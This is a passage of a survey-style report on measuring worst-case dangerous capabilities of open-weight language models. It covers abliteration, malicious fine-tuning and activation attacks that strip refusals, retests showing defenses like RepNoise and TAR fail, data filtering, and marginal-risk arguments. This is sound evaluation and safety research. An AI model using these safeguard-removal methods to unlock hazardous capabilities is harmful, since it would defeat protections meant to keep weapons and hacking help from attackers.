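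Evaluators test a handful of modifications, and the best score among them is a lower bound on W(B). Suppose a developer considers 60% on some test dangerous, and the best of twelve modified copies scores 48%. The worst case is then at least 48%, but a thirteenth copy might score 65%. If one of the twelve scores 63%, on the other hand, the model has crossed the line, however badly the other eleven did. (The evaluator should retest the winner on fresh questions, as CAISI did with its hijacking texts.)

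A bigger budget allows everything a smaller one does, so W(B) can only rise or stay level as B grows. An untrained person with a desktop computer can download an abliterated copy someone else made. A skilled team with a million dollars can retrain the model for months. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could build a new model from scratch, so W(B) would be the same with or without the release.

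The evaluator therefore has to pick a budget, and that choice can decide whether the model passes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that misuse evaluations are often opaque and asks evaluators to specify which threat actor they are modeling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Testing on a hobbyist's budget helps evaluators assess the first group but reveals little about what the second could do.

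Even with a fixed budget, nobody has a reliable way to estimate how far the best tested score is below the true maximum. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists rigorous worst-case estimation under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### What tampering reveals about unseen prompts

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found, in apparent contradiction to the points above, that tampering tests give conservative estimates, meaning ones that err on the side of caution. They borrowed the idea from safety engineering, where engineers test a building under heavier loads than it should ever have to carry.

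The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model per method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then tried 11 attacks on each model, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or the internal activity. They measured biology knowledge relevant to weapons with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%.

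The original Llama model scored 70%. An unlearning method called ELM lowered the score to 24%. The best prompt attack then raised it to 38%, and the best tampering attack to 71%. A second method, representation rerouting, lowered the original score to 26%. The best prompt attack raised that to 28%, and the best tampering attack to 66%. An evaluator who tested the second model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

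On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack, which was a fair stand-in for an unforeseen jailbreak because most of the team could not see it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models. Evaluators of closed models cannot predict future jailbreaks, but they too can use this result by fine-tuning the model now and treating its score as a cautious estimate of how well those jailbreaks could work.

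The apparent contradiction disappears once the three quantities are in order:

best prompt attack ≤ best tampering attack tried ≤ W(B).

The first inequality is an observation that held for 60 or 64 of the 65 models, depending on the prompt attack. The second follows from the definition, provided the tampering was within budget. The same tampering score can therefore overestimate what people will achieve with prompts and underestimate what a better-funded modifier will achieve. The fine-tuning attacks of Che and colleagues took very little effort, at most 16 training steps. A developer who ran the same test could correctly call the result conservative for jailbreaks, but would have learned little about what a laboratory could do with a million dollars.

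The 65 models are also weaker evidence for the first inequality than their number suggests, because all of them descend from one small model and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs. On the original Llama model, in which no knowledge had been suppressed, the best prompt attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Fine-tuning's large advantage seems to depend on there being suppressed knowledge to recover.

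### OpenAI's attempt on its own model

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes a far richer attacker, with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), the ability to collect specialized data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. The attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI played the attacker itself, using its most effective internal methods to further train a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion weights.

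The company first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA held up. It then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. For biology, it taught the model to use a web browser and trained it on a mix of specialist questions and tasks. For hacking, it had the model practice on 264 puzzles with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

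OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, o3 was below the "High" level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released a month before gpt-oss, as High in biology.

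The table gives the results of OpenAI's own four biology tests after the further training.

| Test | Task | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating biological threats | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | No comparison in the text | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
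| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below | Below | Clearly above |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

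Hacking performance improved much less. On professional-level puzzles, which OpenAI had kept out of the training, the modified model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error and the model remained below o3. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks that require a chain of steps, and no model completed any of them without hints. The browser hardly helped. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful with it in only 4%.

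OpenAI also estimated how much repeated attempts would raise the model's success rate. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so OpenAI replaced k with k^α, where an α below 1 means that each repeat adds less than an independent attempt would. The fitted curve implies that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Somebody searching downloaded source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. An estimate of an attacker's resources should therefore include the number of attempts they can make, as well as the cost of training.

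OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. Since the modified model generally performed below o3, and o3 was below the High threshold, the company saw no sign that an attacker could get gpt-oss to reach it. These findings contributed to its decision to release the weights. The study does not include a final judgment on risk, which OpenAI made separately.

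The biology half of this is fairly good evidence. The training clearly worked, since some scores rose a great deal, and the model still fell short of o3 on most tests. OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to them. That error overstates the added risk rather than hiding it, but the argument from existing models has other problems.

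The hacking results are harder to interpret. The training may have changed almost nothing because the model was already close to its limit, or because it was the wrong kind of training. OpenAI favors the first explanation, because the model had already had extensive training in agent work. OpenAI also tried several other methods, and none added more than four points. But it reports that most failures were general mistakes, such as misjudging how long a command would take or abandoning a promising approach. An agent framework that tracks progress and divides the work might prevent some of them. OpenAI used simple tools and lists that as a limitation, citing earlier work in which more elaborate frameworks improved results.

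Two other limitations concern data. The training sets were small and had gaps, including no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI also did not restore the hazardous biology texts it had filtered from the original training data, which a determined attacker might do. OpenAI has some evidence that restoring them would not help an attacker much. Its o4-mini model, which did not have the same reduction in biology data, performed about as well as gpt-oss on general benchmarks and no better than expected on biology.

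### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review the method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only better elicitation or additional tests. The recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

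The material METR first received was also about a different model, o4-mini. It consisted of an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from the model after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss, taking the reviewers' comments into account, and METR read the published results. METR reviewed the method and the paper but did not repeat any of the training.

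METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, one on safeguards and three requests for information. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight, including five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. METR marked six of the 17 as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA test more thoroughly | Fixed an earlier version that overestimated performance, and reran all models |
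| Train on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added a purpose-built set of similar tasks |
| Plot how scores change with more computing at test time | Published this for one biology test |
| Clarify the compute, skill and data assumed for low-resource attackers | Described the assumed attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a copy trained only to stop refusing |
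| Give clear criteria for the High level, and reasons for using ProtocolQA | Explained the choice of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. ProtocolQA appears so often because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 fell short of the expert baseline. If OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High depended on that one test, a flaw in it could have led OpenAI to misclassify both o3 and gpt-oss.

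Outsiders cannot tell whether it did. OpenAI describes its classification as a holistic process that also considers threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, the company replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. This matters more than the other five items because the study produced a lower bound on worst-case capability, and readers need to know what to compare that bound with to judge whether it is comfortably low.

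Publishing criteria in advance seems feasible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of how much a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evaluation used measurable, falsifiable thresholds set before data collection. The model exceeded some of them, but passed a retest against the same thresholds after its developer changed the training and the content filter. The filter would have provided little protection if the model had been open-weight.

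METR also mentions a case that OpenAI's threat model excludes. A biology start-up might extensively retrain gpt-oss for its own research and publish the new weights. An attacker who downloaded them would benefit from the start-up's money and expertise, and could adapt the model for harm on a small budget. This seems a serious omission, because people normally improve and republish open-weight models. A developer could account for it by assuming a larger budget than any single attacker is likely to have.

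Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. Thinking Machines, an American company, later reported similar work on its model Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by four independent organizations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

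### Testing copies without refusals

Most developers cannot spend millions of dollars attacking their own model. A much cheaper test is to remove the model's refusals and see what it can then do. Abliteration removes them without further training, so even a university can afford the test.

The Swiss team behind Apertus 1.5, an open model in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), made an abliterated copy of every release candidate as part of its release process, according to *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). When its manual tests assumed a malicious user, the team tested both the copy and the original. It also gave outside evaluators access to the copies. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, examined help with weapons such as chemical agents and explosives, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland examined hacking.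 A single serious and likely risk was enough to block the release.

The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The abliterated copies produced realistic-looking weapon recipes, but none contained enough information to make the weapon at home or went beyond what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the model of limited use for hacking and much weaker at it than other common open-weight models. The model also followed output formats too unreliably for automated attacks. The team judged the candidates safe to release.

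This test addresses an important question that CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 left open: what information the model can give when it isn't refusing. But the assumed attacker was a moderately sophisticated person working at home who only writes prompts. Xu and colleagues excluded the making of biological and nuclear weapons because they judged that such a person could not get the equipment or materials. They consider those tests a priority for frontier models rather than for one of this size. They also withhold the detailed criteria, because a list of what makes a weapons answer useful would help an attacker. Readers therefore get verdicts without scores, although the team offers the full review on request.

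In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) present free software that removes a model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or abliteration, and measures its dangerous capabilities before and after. They call the difference the safety gap.

They would have liked to ask models realistic dangerous questions and have experts grade the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one would be risky. They combine two measurements instead. The first is accuracy on WMDP, the larger test that includes WMDP-Bio. Its questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The second is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, from a set of 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. The product is the model's "effective dangerous capability":

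E = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is E without safeguards minus E with them. In Meta's Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion weights) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from below 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%.

Suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% at both sizes. E then rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The two models look almost equally harmless until the safeguards are removed. This is the best argument for running the test, because a developer who measured only the guarded versions could release larger and larger models and see almost no increase in danger.

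The formula is crude, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by willingness to answer harmful ones, so it overstates the danger if the model is less accurate on the harmful ones. It also counts lucky guesses. A model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of the four-choice questions right, and at 95% compliance its E would be 0.24. Picking the right option also doesn't prove that a model can write usable instructions. After fine-tuning had removed the safeguards, the quality of written answers to ordinary trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, but this drop did not appear in the multiple-choice scores. Abliteration did not cause this drop, so it is the better choice for an evaluator who wants the most capable copy without safeguards.

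On a server with eight high-end processors, the software can modify models of up to about 300 billion weights. GLM-5.2 has well over twice as many, which makes it too large for that setup. More recent toolkits such as *TamperBench* (2026) cover a wider range of attacks and defenses, mainly to test how well safeguards withstand attacks.

Both of these cheaper tests remove refusals without teaching the model anything. OpenAI's results give some idea of how much they miss. In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding the browser, so an abliterated copy with web access might have come close to the expensive version. In hacking, gpt-oss never refused any of the test tasks, so abliteration would have changed nothing. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse on the ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked either. An evaluator has to try further training and better tools to find the worst case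 in hacking for a model like that.

The answer also goes out of date. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, has raised some models well above their advertised performance. As such techniques improve and computing gets cheaper, the same million dollars buys more modification, so W(B) for a fixed sum can rise even though the released weights never change. OpenAI's result describes what its own specialists could get out of gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025. People, including evaluators, can still download the model and apply newer methods.

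## Whether safeguards survive modification

A developer that has trained a model to refuse harmful requests can claim that the model refuses now, that it will keep refusing after ordinary fine-tuning, or that it will keep refusing after someone tampers with it to make it comply. CAISI's 30 cyber requests to GLM-5.2 tested only the first claim. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records needs to know whether the safeguards will survive. Anyone worried about a capable attacker needs evidence about tampering, which is much harder to get.

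*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats accidental loss of safeguards as an average-case problem and tampering as a worst-case one. A researcher could estimate the risk of accidents by sampling typical fine-tuning jobs and counting how many weaken the model's refusals. Sampling is little help in assessing tampering, because an attacker will search for a method that works, even if it is unusual.

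Let C be the class of modifications that a claim covers, h(m) the harmfulness of the model's answers after modification m, and t the highest acceptable level. The safeguard is durable against C if

h(m) ≤ t for every m in C.

The claim is false if any modification pushes h above t. As with worst-case capability, failed attempts can't prove the claim, however many there are, because nobody can try everything in C.

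A developer can make the claim easier to test by choosing a smaller C. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Because the rating specifies the tools and time, a buyer can see what it doesn't cover. A reader can't check a claim of "tamper-resistant" that specifies neither.

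### Two defenses, retested

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to undo with further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, which scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text, then trains the model against simulated tampering so that the scrambling lasts. TAR's developers reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 simulated attackers. Another method from 2024, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal activity on harmful questions toward random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

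Qi and colleagues repeated these tests on the developers' published models. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defense.

TAR's developers reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third restored only some hazardous knowledge, raising the model's WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

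The developers' original figures lay within the range of the new ones, so there is no sign that they misreported anything. They had run each attack once, and the results vary a lot from run to run. If an attack works 20% of the time, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it, but an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Other small changes mattered as much. The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training program with a widely used one. An early version of the TAR model did no better than guessing on WMDP-Bio when it was judged by which answer letter it favored. With no tampering, it scored above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

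TAR's main results were also averages over all 28 attackers, although a real attacker needs only one method that works. The 28 were also fairly similar. In the biosecurity tests, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings.

The most revealing test was further training on harmless, unrelated data, which should not bring back knowledge that a method has removed. But training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and the TAR model largely recovered its hazardous knowledge after training on material that the method was designed to leave intact. Both methods seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

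According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result in tests by other researchers is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. Part of this gap comes from the units. Each step normally uses a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples in batches of 32 make about 310 steps. But RepNoise and TAR still failed in retests that used the same amount of training as the original tests.

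### TamperBench's search for the worst case

*TamperBench* addresses the problem of settings by searching over 40 combinations of them for each pairing of model and threat. It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, against nine tampering threats. Two of the threats fine-tune the model on harmless data to simulate accidents, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal activity while it runs.

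The benchmark scores both safety and usefulness. StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader, gives each answer between 0 and 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, measures usefulness. A modified model counts only if it keeps at least 90% of its original exam score. If u(m) is the exam score after modification m and u₀ the score before, the reported harmfulness is

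H = max h(m), over the settings tried with u(m) ≥ 0.9u₀.

This limit matters because heavy tampering can wreck a model. When the search had no such limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every request but be too inaccurate to help anyone, so counting it would exaggerate the danger. Evaluators also need the exam score from before the tampering, since a defense can look strong merely because it has ruined the model.

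The table shows the worst case across all nine threats for some of the models.

| Model | Worst-case harmfulness | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended models with 7–8 billion weights | 0.86–0.90 | Average of 0.82–0.85 across malicious threats |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | Already 0.64 before tampering |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.89 for the version without later training |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | Exam score of about 45% before tampering |
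| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.87 | Exam score of about 45% before tampering |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.76 | Exam score of about 18% before tampering |

All 21 models exceeded 0.74. CRL, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful requests, barely changed the worst-case score. TAR lowered it by 0.12 but cut the model's exam score by more than half. About 8 points of that loss came from not following the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

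The training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. It made Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with, but it made Llama 3 models slightly more harmful after tampering, apparently because they wrote better answers. There was also no sign that size protects a model. In a smaller test of one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct had harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions.

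TamperBench also applied seven defenses to three models with about 8 billion weights each. None withstood all the threats while leaving the model useful. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70.

These results are strong evidence that the safeguards are not durable, though surviving the same search would not have proved a defense durable. The 10% limit is also a judgment call. Relaxing it to 20% made some models look considerably more harmful, and an attacker who wants help with one task may not care if the model does worse in unrelated subjects. The exam itself is a reasonable proxy for general usefulness, because a drop of 10% or more on it came with a similar drop on four other tests of ability in 79–89% of cases.

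*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) similarly finds that defenses against fine-tuning are vulnerable to simple attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is the wrong standard on its own, because people who host a model themselves can more easily manipulate its prompts or internal activity without changing any weights. A developer might therefore prove that a safeguard resists fine-tuning even though users can bypass it more easily in another way.

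### Safeguards lost by accident

Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens safeguards, though less than malicious tampering does. In *TamperBench*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score was 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. CRL lowered the first score to 0.26 but hardly changed the second.

However, those averages come from the most harmful of the 40 settings tried, and a company adapting a model for customer service doesn't search for the settings that do the most harm. The figure of 0.35 shows how badly an accident could turn out, but is little help in estimating how often accidents happen. For that, an evaluator would have to sample the data and settings that people really use.

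TamperBench includes a weaker attack that may be closer to a careless mistake, a fine-tuning run of at most 64 steps in which 2% of the examples are harmful. A defense called Booster, tuned against this attack, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every defense setting tested.

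A developer could therefore fairly claim that Booster protects Qwen3-8B against a little contaminated data. Qi and colleagues regard such protection as real progress, provided that the developer states which threat it covers. It would be useful to the hospital, which does not want to undo its model's safeguards.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data is currently the strongest candidate for a durable safeguard, because an attacker can't recover knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, each with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights.

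Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list based on about 24,000 documents related to hazardous biology. This flagged roughly 8% of the main training data. The strictest version removed everything flagged, including much harmless biology. For the final phase of training, a more selective version also used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

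The researchers also had to correct the test, WMDP-Bio, because always choosing the longest answer earns 46%, close to the 50% that their unfiltered model reached. For one version, they kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone. For a second, with 1,076 questions, the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their scores on tests of general ability did not fall.

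O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on hazardous-biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defenses that developers add after training. One attack on the models' internal activity was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the models could not compare the options. The researchers suspect it taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology.

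The filtered models also passed the harmless-data test that RepNoise and TAR had failed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, but it did not improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This is better evidence that they lack the knowledge than a low score before fine-tuning, because hidden knowledge would probably have resurfaced.

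It is less clear how much protection 10,000 steps provides. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more for little extra money. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing, since the datasets and tests behind WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether the need for good data would hinder an attacker.

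The attack also restored only a small part of the text the filter removed. If the flagged documents were of average length, the strict filter removed roughly 40 billion tokens from the main training data, over a hundred times as many as the attack used. Most of that text was probably harmless, but some would have helped a model understand the hazardous part. An attacker with a large collection of biology texts might do better than these experiments suggest. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case.

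The *Deep Ignorance* models were also small, were not trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's filtering of training data for the far larger gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody has publicly shown that the *Deep Ignorance* result holds for a model the size of GLM-5.2.

Models trained without toxic text do not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can only limit what a model knows once its refusals are gone, and cannot make the refusals themselves durable.

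### When the missing information is supplied

A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and asked each one with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but every combination of defenses failed when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract.

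This matters because agent frameworks routinely give models a web browser. The researchers reply that a person can find any information that a search tool can, so the model adds little. That is persuasive when the answer is in one abstract, but less so for a long project in which somebody has to know what to search for, combine several papers and notice when a procedure has gone wrong.

The open-book result may understate the value of filtering. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models that compares a model lacking the relevant knowledge with one that has it when both can search. Without such a test on realistic tasks, it is hard to judge how much protection remains once a filtered model has internet access.

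### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing hacking data

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, targeting hacking skills instead of biology knowledge. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

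The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

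Few developers publish such a comparison. It shows that removing the data had an effect, but a small one. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. Two more attempts per task would then raise the released model's score above 90.5%. Real attempts are not independent, so the number of extra attempts needed is probably higher.

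The comparison shows that the released model starts from a lower score, but it does not test durability because Moonshot reported no results after further training. An evaluator could test this by giving both versions the same additional security training and tracking their scores as the cost rises. The cuts would be a substantial safeguard if the released model still trailed after weeks of well-funded training, but would provide very little protection if it caught up after a few hundred steps.

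Moonshot's cuts may be less durable than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, whereas Moonshot made its cuts later, in a model built on the same base as Kimi K3. The model also kept the general coding ability that exploits depend on, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. OpenAI's extra training on hacking barely improved gpt-oss, so the points lost to Moonshot's cuts might be hard to restore. However, the Kimi version without the cuts shows that a model of this design can reach the higher score.

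Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that advance the overall frontier of hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts the new Kimi model only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark even after the cuts, so a modified version that regained the lost ability might close the gap. An attacker may not bother to make one, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test.

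## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what is already available

An attacker who can already download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash may gain little from the slightly weaker Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers often defend a release on such grounds, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. The quantity at issue is marginal risk, the difference between two situations:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm in the baseline situation.

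Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that this difference is easier to estimate than the total risk, because catastrophes are rare and nobody has good data on their probability. But estimating it requires choosing a baseline, and much of the dispute over open weights is about that choice.

### Six steps and two worked cases

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate over open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They adapted a six-step analysis from computer security and applied it to two kinds of misuse.

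| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
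| 3. Existing defenses | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Takedowns by online platforms |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use of open models | Real incidents; non-experts can now depict a specific person |
| 5. Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models | The models run on a phone, so containing them is not feasible |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance doesn't shift dramatically | Misuse of models already released will continue |
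| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The second and third steps prevent an analyst from counting old dangers as new ones. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen duplicates an existing risk, and a spam filter may catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The incomplete studies cannot show on their own that open models increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline.

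Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software flaws is out of date. It depended on no known misuse and a stable balance between attack and defense. GLM-5.3 has since helped researchers find and combine unknown flaws in a browser. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated both conditions, readers can see why the analysis now needs redoing.

### The case for release, premise by premise

The usual argument for releasing a model runs as follows:

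1. A comparable ability is already available.
2. A malicious user could get it and use it as easily as the new model.
3. The release therefore adds little risk.

The first premise can fail because models that seem "comparable" may not be. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer may rely on rivals' own announcements, which are based on different tests and sometimes exaggerated. Two models with similar average scores can also differ in the one ability that attackers were missing. GLM-5.2 had good technique on short hacking tasks but solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable over a long attack, and better at keeping track of its progress and recovering from failed approaches. An evaluator who compared the two models only on short tasks could have missed most of what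 Kimi K3 added.

The second premise fails more often. UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate attack that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. The best two had succeeded six and seven times in ten. The institutes had tested the closed models with their filters off, so these results don't show that attackers already had access to something better than Kimi K3.

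Suppose an attack takes 20 requests, and the provider of a closed model has a 10% chance of detecting each one and closing the account. The attacker gets through all 20 with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. With a downloaded model, no provider is monitoring the requests, so the probability is 100%. Real attackers can narrow this gap by opening new accounts or splitting the work between providers. Still, a downloaded model is more available to a malicious user than a closed model with the same scores, because no provider can refuse service.

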